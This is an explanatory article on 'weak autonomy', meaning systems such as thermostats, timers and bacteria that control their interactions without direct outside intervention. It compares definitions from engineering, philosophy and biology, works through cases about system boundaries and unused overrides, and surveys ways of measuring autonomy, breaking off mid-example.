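# Weak autonomy: controlling one's own interactions with the environment without direct outside intervention

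## What is weak autonomy?

A system is weakly autonomous if it controls its own interactions with its environment without direct outside intervention. It doesn't matter where the system's rules and goals come from, so a machine can be weakly autonomous even if an engineer decided in advance everything it will ever do. "Weak autonomy" is not a standard term. Engineers, computer scientists and philosophers have several names for roughly this property. They often just call it "autonomy", which causes confusion because other people use that word for a much more demanding property.

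An irrigation timer that opens a valve at six each morning, a thermostat that switches a heater on and off according to the room's temperature, and a bacterium swimming towards food all have weak autonomy. A toy car that a child drives by remote control does not. The car has its own motor and battery, but the child chooses every turn while it is moving. This is direct external intervention, which means that an outside party chooses or alters a system's actions while the system operates. Nobody does this to the timer, the thermostat or the bacterium.

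The word "direct" matters. The timer's owner did influence the watering, back in spring, by choosing six o'clock, and the manufacturer influenced it before that. But both of them did so by fixing a rule, and the timer has applied the rule ever since without their help. This is prearranged operation: the rule was in place before the system started running. The thermostat's operation is prearranged too, even though its behaviour varies with the weather, because the response to each temperature is itself part of the rule. (The bacterium's rule has no author. It came from evolution.)

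The definition also needs to limit what counts as intervention. A draught that cools the room changes what a thermostat does, but thermostats are meant to respond to such changes. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung therefore counts only intentional intervention from outside. A system whose owner could override it but doesn't is harder to classify. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) agrees that an autonomous system's goals can have any origin, but requires that no one retain authority over their pursuit. It calls an agent "delegated" instead if its owner can still revoke its goals. Weak autonomy depends only on whether anyone actually chooses or alters the system's actions while it runs.

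### Open-loop and closed-loop control

The timer and the thermostat both run unattended, but only the thermostat measures the results of its actions. The timer is an open-loop controller, which acts on a fixed schedule, so it opens the valve at six even if it rained all night. The thermostat is a closed-loop controller, which acts on measurements that include the effects of its own earlier actions. When it switches on the heater, the room warms, and the sensor's next reading is higher.

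Almost all domestic thermostats use on-off control, according to the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control*, a teaching page. The crudest version would switch the heater on below the chosen temperature (the set-point) and off above it, but then small flickers in the reading near the set-point would switch the heater rapidly back and forth. Designers therefore make the switching-on temperature slightly lower than the switching-off temperature. The gap is the dead band; Exeter's name for it is hysteresis. Write $T$ for the measured temperature, $T_s$ for the set-point and $H$ for the width of the gap, and suppose that the gap is centred on the set-point. The rule is then

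$$
\text{heater} = \begin{cases} \text{on} & \text{if } T < T_s - H/2 \\ \text{off} & \text{if } T > T_s + H/2 \\ \text{as it was} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

With a set-point of 20 °C and a gap of 1 °C, the heater turns on below 19.5 °C and off above 20.5 °C. At 20.1 °C it could be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last, so even a thermostat needs one bit of memory. The rule does not keep the temperature inside the band. In the University of Exeter's oven example, the temperature swings well beyond the band because the heating element stores so much heat.

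The bacterium is also in a closed loop, since where it swims determines how much food it senses next. A gardener can make the timer part of a closed loop too. UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural extension service, describes a setup in which a probe buried among the roots estimates the soil's water content, and a controller uses the reading to open or close a switch in the wiring between the timer and the valve. The timer still sends its signal at six, but the valve opens only if the soil is dry enough. The loop is closed because yesterday's watering affects today's reading.

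An older Florida sheet, *Smart Irrigation Controllers*, calls the plain time clock "dumb" and says that feedback, from either soil moisture or climate measurements, makes a controller smart. Strictly speaking, climate measurements aren't feedback, because watering a lawn does not change the weather. A controller that reads only the weather responds to its surroundings but doesn't measure the effects of its own actions.

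Whether a system's loop is open or closed doesn't determine whether it is weakly autonomous. The timer is weakly autonomous, although its loop is open. The toy car is part of a closed loop but isn't weakly autonomous, because the loop depends on the child, who watches where the car goes and corrects the steering.

Some authors do include the closed loop in their definition. Franklin and Graesser, in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, require an "autonomous agent" to sense its environment and act on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. They accept that a thermostat and a bacterium both qualify. An ordinary payroll program fails because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. The irrigation timer would presumably fail too, because it senses only the time.

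### Weak autonomy and weak agency

In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings set out four properties that go with the most general use of the word "agent". Franklin and Graesser reproduce the list. Autonomy heads it: agents "operate without the direct intervention of humans or others", and they also "have some kind of control over their actions and internal state". Then come:

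- social ability: agents interact with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language;
- reactivity: agents perceive their environment and respond in good time to changes in it;
- pro-activeness: agents do more than respond, and take the initiative in goal-directed behaviour.

The autonomy clause is very close to the definition of weak autonomy. The toy car fails its condition on intervention, and would still fail if a computer operated the handset, since the "others" need not be human. A stone rolling downhill meets that condition because nobody directs it, but it fails the condition on control because it controls nothing. The thermostat does control its internal state, which is the one bit that the dead band requires.

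Wooldridge and Jennings called the four properties together a "weak notion of agency", to distinguish it from a stronger one. Weak agency in this sense requires much more than weak autonomy. The timer has autonomy and, on any ordinary reading, none of the other properties. The thermostat is also reactive, but it communicates with no other agent. Every weak agent is therefore weakly autonomous, but many weakly autonomous systems lack at least one of the other properties.

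*A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, 2024) uses "weak" in another sense. It defines "weak autonomous agency" as control of one's own state, plus reactivity and persistence. The strong kind adds goal-orientation and pro-activity. A thermostat would plausibly count as weak under this definition, but the plain timer would not, because it doesn't react to anything around it.

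### Other names for the same property

Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, reviewed how researchers in artificial life and neighbouring fields use the word and found no commonly accepted definition. People in engineering commonly call a robot autonomous if it can interact with its environment without ongoing human intervention, which is essentially the same as weak autonomy. Froese and colleagues point out that this usage can include agents whose behaviour a designer has specified completely.

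The engineering usage is imprecise, though. The roboticist Rodney Brooks applied the word to robots without a tether, which carry all their power and computing on board. A battery-powered toy car carries its own power but not its computing. The broadest usage covers even remotely controlled vehicles such as a Mars explorer, so it would include the toy car. Froese and colleagues note that mathematicians use the word in an unrelated sense, calling a dynamical system autonomous if its law does not depend on time. The thermostat's rule above meets that condition, but the timer's rule refers to six o'clock and so doesn't meet it unless the clock is treated as part of the system.

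For Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), a machine is autonomous if its computer can respond to inputs from its surroundings by following "a complex algorithm", with no person supplying input at the time (quoted in Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*). Formosa and colleagues say that an autonomous vehicle that can navigate different routes by itself has this basic autonomy, while a remote-controlled car that needs constant human input lacks it. Read literally, this description is narrower than weak autonomy, because the timer has no environmental inputs and a rule with two thresholds is hardly a complex algorithm. But both share the central condition that no human supplies input while the system runs.

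Recent work on AI agents still uses "autonomy" in this sense. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to "operate without user involvement", where the user may be another AI agent. In that paper, involvement ranges from direct control to light supervision, so autonomy is a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) likewise centres its discussion of autonomy on the capacity to act "without external direction or control".

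Other writers would not call most of these systems autonomous. Luck and d'Inverno's *Autonomy* reports Luc Steels's view that an autonomous system must be automatic and must also be able to form and adapt its behaviour while it operates. On his account, most robots are only automatic, because they are not independent of their designers' control. An article from HIIG, a Berlin research institute, separates automatic systems, which react to a threshold value, from automated ones, which follow detailed predetermined rules, and reserves "autonomous" for what comes after both. That would make the thermostat automatic and the timer automated. The disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, since Steels could accept that a thermostat runs without anyone intervening and still not call it autonomous.

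### Strong autonomy

Philosophers have usually meant something stronger by "autonomy". Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, writes that the engineers' notion seems "oddly weak" from a philosophical perspective. The word comes from the Greek *auto*, "by oneself", and *nomos*, "law", and Kant used it for the capacity to "give oneself the law", that is, to decide one's own goal or principle of action. Strong autonomy is this capacity to set or revise one's own goals or principles.

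Machines can become much more independent without acquiring strong autonomy. Totschnig observes that assembly-line robots perform reliably because people have meticulously prepared their surroundings. A self-driving car has to cope with unprepared surroundings, and it selects a course of action in each situation without human help. But its designers gave it its purpose, which is to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another. The only open question is whether it can carry out that general instruction in a particular case. For Totschnig, strong autonomy would require something like an agent that decides by itself to devote its efforts to gaining knowledge or achieving justice.

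Luck and d'Inverno draw the contrast in almost the same terms. On what they call the strong view, autonomous agents generate their own goals from motivations. Their example is greed, which is not itself a goal because it specifies no state of affairs to achieve, but which may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. They treat autonomy on the strong view as absolute, while on the weak view it amounts to independence, which comes in degrees. Their strong view is still weaker than Kant's, because they allow that a designer might choose an agent's motivations. An agent with built-in greed could decide by itself to rob a bank but never be able to question its greed.

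Tollon, discussing a 2014 account by Johnson and Noorman, distinguishes the engineering sense of autonomy (acting independently of substantive human control) from a moral sense that has traditionally grounded many notions of human responsibility. The distinction matters because calling a machine autonomous in the engineering sense leaves open whether it can bear blame.

Each kind of autonomy can exist without the other. The self-driving car is weakly autonomous but doesn't choose its purpose. None of the four cases, including the bacterium, has strong autonomy. While guards march a prisoner from his cell to the yard, he has very little control over his movements, but he can still decide what principles to live by.

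### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

Froese and colleagues sort the many uses of "autonomy" into two classes. Behavioural autonomy concerns how a system interacts with its surroundings, while constitutive autonomy concerns whether it produces and maintains itself. The bacterium, unlike the thermostat, has constitutive autonomy, which doesn't involve choosing goals.

Weak autonomy is an undemanding behavioural notion. Other behavioural accounts also require the system to satisfy some goal, or to perform its task robustly and flexibly in a real environment. Froese and colleagues themselves think that many artificial agents meet the bare requirement of running without human intervention almost trivially. All of the behavioural accounts allow a designer to impose the system's identity from outside, by deciding what counts as the robot and what counts as its environment.

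The constitutive approach began in theoretical biology in the 1970s with Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana's concept of *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which continuously regenerate the network and mark the system off as a distinct unit. For example, a bacterium's metabolism builds the membrane and enzymes that keep the metabolism going. A thermostat is not autopoietic, because a factory made it and switching the heater on and off does not renew a corroded contact. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe concluded in 1974 that machines of this sort are non-autonomous by constitution, since what they do does not affect their continued existence as units.

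Varela later loosened the requirement, partly because people also want to call some artificial and social systems autonomous. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), he required only organizational closure, which means that the system's processes depend on one another for their generation and realization and together form a recognizable unit. They need not physically produce anything. Current robots would generally still fail to meet this looser requirement.

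Varela treated autopoiesis as all or nothing. Froese and colleagues are open to a graded version, and suggest a possible scale that runs from negative feedback (correction that opposes a deviation, as in a thermostat) through homeostasis (the maintenance of steady internal conditions) to autopoiesis. They call this a move from a "weaker" to a "stronger" sense of autonomy. These terms are easy to misread because the scale measures how a system is organized. A bacterium is at the top because it makes itself, even though it doesn't choose what it swims towards.

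## What counts as the system's own control, and what as outside intervention?

It isn't obvious why a thermostat controls its own interactions and a rock rolling down a hill doesn't. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) discuss these two examples, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They point out that having a goal isn't enough to distinguish the two, because an observer can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. The rock's goal could be to roll down the hill, or to convince everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals requires a principle about which goals are meaningful, and Abel and colleagues think the choice of principle is arbitrary.

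### Control

Weak autonomy requires selection, not a goal, so it can avoid this problem. A system controls an interaction if several interactions are possible and a state inside the system determines which one occurs.

Suppose a thermostat has a dead band from 19 °C to 21 °C, its heater is initially off, and its sensor takes six readings. The last column shows a cruder thermostat with no memory, which turns the heater on below 20 °C and off otherwise.

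| Reading | Temperature | Heater before | Heater after | Heater under the memoryless rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 °C | off | off | off |
| 2 | 18.8 °C | off | on | on |
| 3 | 20.0 °C | on | on | off |
| 4 | 21.2 °C | on | off | off |
| 5 | 20.0 °C | off | off | off |
| 6 | 18.9 °C | off | on | on |

The sensor reads 20.0 °C on the first, third and fifth readings, but the heater stays on after the third and off after the other two. The thermostat's stored bit determines whether the heater stays on or off at that temperature.

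Control doesn't require memory. A memoryless thermostat has sensor states and output states but nothing in between, yet it controls the heater because the state of its sensor determines whether the heater is on. This example is adapted from *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, where the thermostat runs an air conditioner. Control doesn't require sensing either. In an irrigation timer, the position of the clock determines whether the valve is open.

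A rock bouncing down a hillside has internal states too. Its shape and spin affect which way it bounces, and its spin carries over from earlier bounces much as the thermostat's bit carries over from earlier readings. But nothing in the rock works as a switch. A small change inside the thermostat releases energy that did not come from the cold air that triggered it, whereas the rock's path is just what gravity and the hillside do to an object of that shape. Abel and colleagues similarly contrast a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird that flaps its wings. They don't think this contrast is absolute, because they argue, drawing on earlier work on causal models, that whether a system is the source of its action depends on which variables the model includes. So there may be borderline cases, but the rock isn't one on any description that people would normally find useful.

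### What lies outside the system

Whether an intervention counts as external depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick could be part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, one could draw the boundary of a learning program around its entire neural network and its random-number generator, or only around the network's last few layers.

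Whether control counts as the system's own depends mainly on whether its boundary includes the operator. A remote-controlled toy car is not weakly autonomous, because the child steering it is outside the system. If the system includes the car, the handset and the child, nobody outside is steering it, so it is weakly autonomous.

Whether the programmer counts as part of the system matters only when the programmer acts. Suppose the owner of an irrigation timer moves the watering from six o'clock to five. This is an outside intervention unless the owner counts as part of the system, in which case the system has revised its own schedule and might even seem strongly autonomous. On days when the owner leaves the timer alone, it is weakly autonomous either way.

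Supplying a system with power usually doesn't count as outside intervention. The thermostat needs electricity, but the power supply doesn't determine what it does at 18.8 °C. On a traditional model railway, however, the driver controls a locomotive's speed by varying the voltage supplied through the rails, so the locomotive is not weakly autonomous. If an electronic box varies the voltage on a fixed timetable instead, the locomotive alone still isn't weakly autonomous, but the locomotive, rails and box together are.

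Abel and colleagues call the choice of boundary arbitrary, but they also accept that a different boundary picks out a different agent. The two verdicts on the toy car don't contradict each other, because they are about different systems. Once somebody has fixed the boundary, whether anyone outside it is steering is a factual question. The risk is that somebody shifts the boundary without saying so. A company could advertise a delivery robot as autonomous while staff in a control room drive it, even though only the robot and the staff together would be autonomous.

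One could instead look for boundaries that don't depend on an observer. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of simulated agents, suggests that an agent might need stable causal borders that it defines and maintains itself. A bacterium plausibly meets this condition, but a thermostat doesn't, so a thermostat would have no boundary of its own and could not be an agent. The condition is reasonable for constitutive autonomy, but anyone who calls thermostats weakly autonomous has to accept boundaries that people draw.

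### Direct influence

Barber and Martin (2002), in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, extend the common idea of autonomy as freedom from human intervention to include intervention by any other agent, because in a large network of programs the nearest human may have little to do with what a particular program does. But no agent is free from all intervention. Others can change its environment, give it information that changes its beliefs, or take part in deciding how it should pursue its goals. Barber and Martin treat only the last as reducing autonomy in its main sense. They define an agent's degree of autonomy for a given goal as how free its decisions about pursuing that goal are from intervention by any other agent.

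In their review, Goodrich and colleagues quote an earlier version of this definition and contrast it with accounts that treat autonomy as a social relation. In Hexmoor's account, for example, a device is autonomous if it faithfully carries and acts on a person's preferences. The two kinds of account can overlap. A thermostat carries its owner's preference for 20 °C and switches the heater on and off without help.

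Barber and Martin think that people who argue over whether a thermostat is autonomous are disagreeing about which of its goals matters most. The thermostat keeps the temperature within a range autonomously, but it doesn't choose the set-point itself.

Design and initial programming count only as indirect influences on a weakly autonomous system. Huber makes the same distinction in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, a 1999 symposium paper. BDI architectures are designs for software that explicitly stores its beliefs, goals and commitments to particular plans. Huber's own design, JAM, loads its first beliefs, goals and plans from text files at start-up, and he counts these as internal. If another program later sends JAM one of the same plans, he counts it as an outside influence.

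Maintenance can count as outside intervention if it determines what the system does. Replacing a timer's battery doesn't determine any of its actions. Installing software that changes its schedule does, at least if the timer is running at the time, and so does turning up a thermostat's dial in a cool room. But the device then follows its new settings unattended, so weak autonomy has to be judged over a period of time. A thermostat whose owner adjusts it each November is weakly autonomous for nearly the whole year. If the owner adjusts it every two minutes, the owner is controlling the heater almost directly.

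The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act. They call human intervention direct if it goes through manual controls, and indirect if it goes through automated controls that let people delegate or supervise. "Direct" has a different meaning for weak autonomy, where the equipment doesn't matter. Someone who chooses a robot's next movement through three layers of software still intervenes directly.

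### Intervention and ordinary input

Every useful machine takes input from outside, and not all of that input can count as intervention. A start button, a sensor reading and a prompt to a language model differ in how much they determine what the system does.

A start button determines only when a system begins. Goodrich and colleagues use a toaster as an example of mere automation, because it may toast every kind of bread for the same time, regardless of how easily the bread burns. A person starts the toasting by pressing the lever, but the toaster's own timer stops it, so the toaster is weakly autonomous while it is toasting. An ordinary light switch also starts something, but the lamp then has nothing to select.

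A sensor reading normally determines what a system does only through the system's own rule. A reading of 18.8 °C, for example, turns on the heater only because of how the thermostat works. A tenant who wants more heat could exploit this rule by holding an ice pack against the thermostat. Barber and Martin classify interventions by their main effect, so they would presumably count this as a change to the environment, which leaves the thermostat's autonomy intact. Dung's account counts any intentional intervention from outside, so the ice pack would reduce the thermostat's autonomy. The definition of weak autonomy gives the same result as Dung's account, because the tenant is using the sensor to choose what the heater does while the system runs.

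The thermostat works the same way whether the tenant or the weather causes the cold, so examining its insides alone could not show that it is weakly autonomous. Huber argues more generally that autonomy is a relation between an agent and outside influences. He criticises accounts that assess autonomy from the agent's own features, such as having several goals and being free to choose between them, because an agent could have all of these while an outside force dominated its goals.

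Prompts are harder to classify. Dung says that a system is minimally autonomous only if it can start behaving by itself. He puts ChatGPT with television sets, which stay inactive until someone activates them, and contrasts both with animals and with video-game characters that act continuously. The European Commission takes the opposite view of manual input. It finds some degree of independence in any system that can generate an output which no human has manually controlled or "explicitly and exactly specified". A language model answering an open question passes this test easily. (So might a thermostat. It would probably still not be an AI system under the Act, which has a separate requirement of inference and excludes systems that only execute rules written by people.)

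The Commission's test fits weak autonomy better. Somebody also had to plug in the irrigation timer and launch the video game, so needing a start can't by itself disqualify a system. Dung's examples differ in how often they need one. The timer is more independent than a chat model, though only in degree, because it needs plugging in once a season while the chat model needs a prompt for every reply.

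How much control the model has also depends on what the prompt asks for. A model asked to "write a poem about rain" chooses almost every word itself, but when it complies with "repeat this sentence exactly," the user is in effect controlling its output directly. Many conversations fall somewhere in between. A user who asks for a poem and then dictates changes line by line takes more and more control of the text, even though each message looks like an ordinary prompt.

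Franklin and Graesser consider an extreme version of this, an agent whose only drive is to do what George tells it. They conclude that even this agent acts autonomously, though on the fuzzy boundary of their definition, because consulting George and obeying him both serve its own agenda. By that reasoning the toy car would be weakly autonomous too, since one could equally say that its single drive is to do what the handset tells it. It is better to consider each of the agent's acts separately, as Barber and Martin do with its goals. The agent controls the step of consulting George, because nobody tells it to do that, but George chooses everything it does afterwards.

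### The payroll program that calls itself

Franklin and Graesser reviewed an IBM definition that required an agent to have "some degree of independence or autonomy". They asked whether anyone would stretch this definition to include a payroll program, and then asked the same about one that "called itself on a certain day of each month".

They didn't answer the second question directly, but their definition of an autonomous agent suggests how they might have answered it. An ordinary payroll program fails the definition partly because it stops after each run. Having the program call itself would partly solve this, but something still has to keep track of the date between runs, and that is often a separate scheduling program. If the scheduler is inside the system's boundary, the system runs continuously and starts its own work, but if it is outside, another program still starts the payroll program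 each month.

The lack of feedback remains a problem. If salaries come from a personnel file that the program never alters, then paying people in March doesn't affect what it reads in April. The March payments would affect what it reads if the program kept a running total of each employee's pay and used it to work out the next month's tax. The program would then meet both conditions that the ordinary version fails, though one could still doubt that it has an agenda of its own.

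Weak autonomy doesn't require feedback, so the running total doesn't matter. The self-calling program, together with its scheduler, is weakly autonomous for the same reason as the irrigation timer. Its rule and clock determine what it pays and when, without outside intervention. The version that a clerk starts by hand is also weakly autonomous while it runs, but not over the whole month, because the clerk decides whether it runs.

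Whether the program controls its own interactions can also depend on what else the clerk does. Typing in the hours each employee worked is ordinary input, since the program's rule turns hours into pay. If the clerk types in the amounts to be paid, the program only passes on the clerk's decisions. If the clerk has to approve the payments before they go out, the program controls the calculation but not the payment.

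### An override that nobody uses

Suppose a supervisor watches a machine all day with a hand near the stop button but never presses it. Does the supervisor's presence make the machine less autonomous?

There is a good case that a supervisor who is ready and able to intervene guides the system even without intervening. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a driver whose car is coasting downhill at a satisfactory speed and direction. The driver doesn't touch the controls but still guides the car, because they are ready and able to intervene. Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, stresses that this kind of guidance requires the ability to intervene but not actual intervention. The supervisor seems to be in the same position as the driver.

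Huber's account also supports this answer. He measures autonomy by the layers of reasoning and representation between outside influences and an agent's internal states, along the shortest route. In JAM, one of the shortest routes goes through an optional procedure called the Observer. Huber advises against using the Observer to give the agent new intentions, but he counts that route because someone could use it. Definitions that refer to design support the answer too. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a decision that developers make separately from how capable the agent is. A machine designed to work under a supervisor still has that design when the supervisor does nothing.

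Frankfurt also gave the best-known example supporting the opposite answer. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can make him do it, but will intervene only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black. By the same reasoning, the supervisor's readiness to intervene would seem not to reduce the machine's control over its own actions.

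Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's two views are incompatible. His main argument is that if Black did step in, Jones would not be guiding his own behaviour, so the resulting action would not be Jones's. In a footnote, Di Nucci adds that on the guidance view Black seems to participate even if he never steps in, because he can still correct or stop what Jones does. On that view, a supervisor who can correct or stop a system also participates in what it does.

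On the guidance view, an outsider who could stop a machine reduces its autonomy only if, like Frankfurt's driver, they are prepared to intervene and in a position to do so effectively. Most passers-by don't meet both conditions, so the view doesn't make autonomy far too rare, even though anyone with a hammer can stop a timer. More awkwardly, the view implies that a machine becomes more autonomous when its supervisor falls asleep. Even this isn't absurd if autonomy is a relation to outside influences, as the ice pack example suggests.

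Both answers are right, because they concern different facts. The guidance view is about who has power over the machine, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust it. Weak autonomy is about who chose what the machine actually did, so Black's case is the better guide to it. If the supervisor never chose or altered an action, the machine controlled its own interactions all day. But we can infer little from this about what would have happened if the machine had started to do something the supervisor disliked. The conclusion also doesn't apply to a machine that must wait for permission, because the supervisor then decides whether each action occurs.

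The table applies the definition to these cases. Each verdict holds only for the boundary and period given in the first column.

| System and period | What settles which action occurs | Weakly autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, while rolling | Gravity and the hillside, acting on its shape and motion | No: nothing in it selects |
| Thermostat, between adjustments | Its sensor and stored bit | Yes |
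| Thermostat, while a tenant holds an ice pack to it | The tenant, through the sensor | No |
| Toy car, while a child steers it | The child | No |
| Toy car, handset and child together | The child, who is now inside the system | Yes |
| Toaster, after someone presses the lever | Its timer | Yes |
| Language model, answering an open question | Mostly the model | Yes, for that reply |
| Language model, repeating a dictated sentence | The user | No |
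| Agent that obeys George, after consulting him | George | No |
| Payroll program and its scheduler, over a year | Its rule and its clock | Yes |
| Payroll program that a clerk starts, over a year | The clerk decides on each run; the program calculates the pay | Only during each run |
| Machine with a supervisor who never steps in | The machine | Yes, though someone else could take control |
| Machine that needs approval for each action | The machine proposes, and the supervisor decides | Only in what it proposes |

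## How can weak autonomy be measured?

A heater on a timer and a heater on a thermostat both run without anyone directing them, but which is more autonomous depends on the measure. Robotics researchers have measured how long a machine can go without attention, control engineers how much uncertainty it can handle, and information theorists how little its surroundings determine its next state. If the goal is a comfortable room, the thermostat is more autonomous by the control engineers' measure and the timer by the information theorists'.

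### Time without attention

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is roughly how long its operator can ignore it before it stops performing acceptably. An operator who steers a robot by remote control has to watch it constantly, while one who can tell it to turn left at the next intersection can look away until it gets there. The time the operator then needs to instruct it again is the interaction time.

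Suppose that the neglect time is 60 seconds and the interaction time is 20. In each 80-second cycle the robot takes up a quarter of the operator's attention. The operator can use the other three quarters to run more robots. The number of such robots that one person can operate at once is the fan-out:

$$
\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}} = \frac{60 + 20}{20} = 4.
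$$

In the best case, the operator instructs four robots for 20 seconds each and gets back to the first one just as its neglect time runs out. If the operator first needs five seconds to work out what each robot is doing, each visit takes 25 seconds, and only three fit into the cycle.

Fan-out is not itself a measure of autonomy, because it also rises when a robot becomes quicker to direct. Halving the interaction time to 10 seconds raises the fan-out to seven, and so does doubling the neglect time to 120 seconds, but only the longer neglect time makes the robot more autonomous. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood also calculate the interaction effort from the measured fan-out and how long a robot stays active. This is useful because part of an operator's effort is thinking, which is hard to time directly.

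*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the related concept of neglect tolerance to work out how a robot's autonomy and interface design affect the number of robots one person can manage. A neglect time is only meaningful for a particular task and place, because a robot that can cross an empty warehouse unaided might need help every few seconds in a crowded one.

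A simple machine can have a long neglect time. A gardener who spends ten minutes setting an irrigation timer and then ignores it for a 180-day season could in principle look after almost 26,000 timers. Neglect time also measures how often a machine needs intervention, which may differ from how often its operator intervenes. A nervous operator might correct a robot every ten seconds even though its neglect time is 60 seconds.

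### Goals and uncertainties

Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), thinks that calling a system autonomous, like calling a solution optimal, is incomplete unless one adds "with respect to what". His definition therefore refers to some goals, $G$, and some uncertainties, $U$, counting only uncertainties that affect the goals. A system is autonomous relative to them if it can achieve every goal in $G$ despite everything in $U$, without outside help. A car's cruise control, for example, has the goal of holding a speed despite uncertainties such as the slope of the road, gusts of wind and whether the engine is cold.

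The definition leaves open how a system achieves its goals, so it doesn't require sensing or feedback, and a timer can satisfy it. If the goal is to run a heater for an hour at six each morning, the weather is irrelevant and only things like power cuts can disrupt the timer. A backup battery would make it more autonomous. But if the goal is to keep the room near 20 °C, a thermostat can handle most weather, while a timer succeeds only when the weather is what its owner expected. Antsaklis points out that open-loop control would be enough if engineers knew everything about a system and its surroundings in advance.

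He then defines the level of autonomy $L$ as a product,

$$
L = M_G \times M_U,
$$

where $M_G$ measures the goals that the system achieves and $M_U$ measures the uncertainties under which it achieves them. An alternative version uses a measure $M_I$ of the outside interventions that the system needs. Antsaklis assumes that this is inversely proportional to $M_U$ and sets $M_I \times M_U = 1$, which gives $L = M_G / M_I$. He illustrates it with two thermostats whose goal is comfort at minimum energy use. The residents have to reset a simple thermostat whenever they go out, come home or go to bed. A smart one uses occupancy sensors and models of comfort at different times of day, so it achieves the same goal with less intervention and has a higher level of autonomy. If the goal were only to hold whatever temperature the residents had chosen, the two would be equal.

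The formula needs numbers for $M_G$ and $M_U$, and it is unclear where they should come from. Antsaklis chose his own values, rather than measuring cars, when he applied the formula to the car industry's scale of driving automation, which runs from level 0 to level 5. The goal at every level is to drive as well as a human in normal road conditions, so he sets $M_G$ to 10 throughout. He sets $M_U$ to 0.1 at level 0 and 10 at level 5, so $L$ rises from 1 to 100.

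Such choices can determine which system ranks higher. Suppose one robot achieves two goals under five kinds of disturbance and another achieves three goals under three. Multiplying goals by disturbances gives scores of 10 and 9. Doubling the weight of a goal that only the second robot has changes the scores to 10 and 12. The ranking holds regardless of such choices only when one system can do everything the other can, under all the same uncertainties, and more. Antsaklis accepts that comparisons become harder when the goals differ.

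Goodrich and colleagues propose a ratio they call fulfilment. One starts the system in every possible state of its task environment and follows each trajectory up to a time limit. Fulfilment is the fraction of trajectories that reach the goal without help. In their example, a thermostat controls an air conditioner and has 20 minutes to cool a room to a chosen temperature or below. If the air conditioner is powerful enough, the thermostat succeeds from every starting temperature, so its fulfilment is 1, even though it can't do much that is interesting.

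They contrast high and low fulfilment using a simulated robot that has to cross a 17-by-17 grid to the opposite corner. In the harder version, the robot moves in its intended direction only 40% of the time. The route passes through narrow gaps, where it would probably hit a wall and incur a penalty, so the policy that maximises its expected reward keeps it near the start. Nobody steers this robot, so it is as weakly autonomous as the thermostat, but it is much worse at its task. Fulfilment and Antsaklis's level both measure self-sufficiency, which is the ability to succeed unaided, whereas weak autonomy doesn't require success.

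### What the environment leaves open

The information-theoretic approach doesn't need a goal. It uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about something. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and that of a two-headed coin toss has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for an observer who already knows some third thing.

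Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: An information theoretic perspective*, start with a system and its environment, and propose a measure of autonomy that they describe as tentative. Take an observer who knows the history of the environment. The measure is how much this observer's predictions of the system's next state improve on learning the system's present state. Write $S_n$ for the state of the system at step $n$ and $E_n$ for the state of the environment. In the notation of Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, the measure is

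$$
\begin{aligned}
A_m &= I(S_{n+1}; S_n \mid E_n, \dots, E_{n-m}) \\
&= H(S_{n+1} \mid E_n, \dots, E_{n-m}) - H(S_{n+1} \mid S_n, E_n, \dots, E_{n-m}),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $H$ is entropy, $I$ is mutual information and the vertical bar means "given". So $A_0$ uses one reading of the environment and $A_1$ uses two.

The first entropy is the observer's uncertainty about what the system does, given the environment. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) explains it as a measure of non-heteronomy, meaning that the environment does not determine what the system does. Randomness alone would make this entropy high, so the formula subtracts the uncertainty that remains when the observer also knows the system's state. For example, a switch that follows a fresh coin toss at every step scores $1 - 1 = 0$.

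Here is an example. At each step the weather is cold, mild or hot, independently of earlier weather and with equal probability. A heater is on or off, and it doesn't affect the weather. Consider three ways of controlling it:

- By remote control, an operator turns the heater on when it is cold and off otherwise. Anyone who knows the weather can predict the heater's next state perfectly, so $A_0 = 0$ bits.
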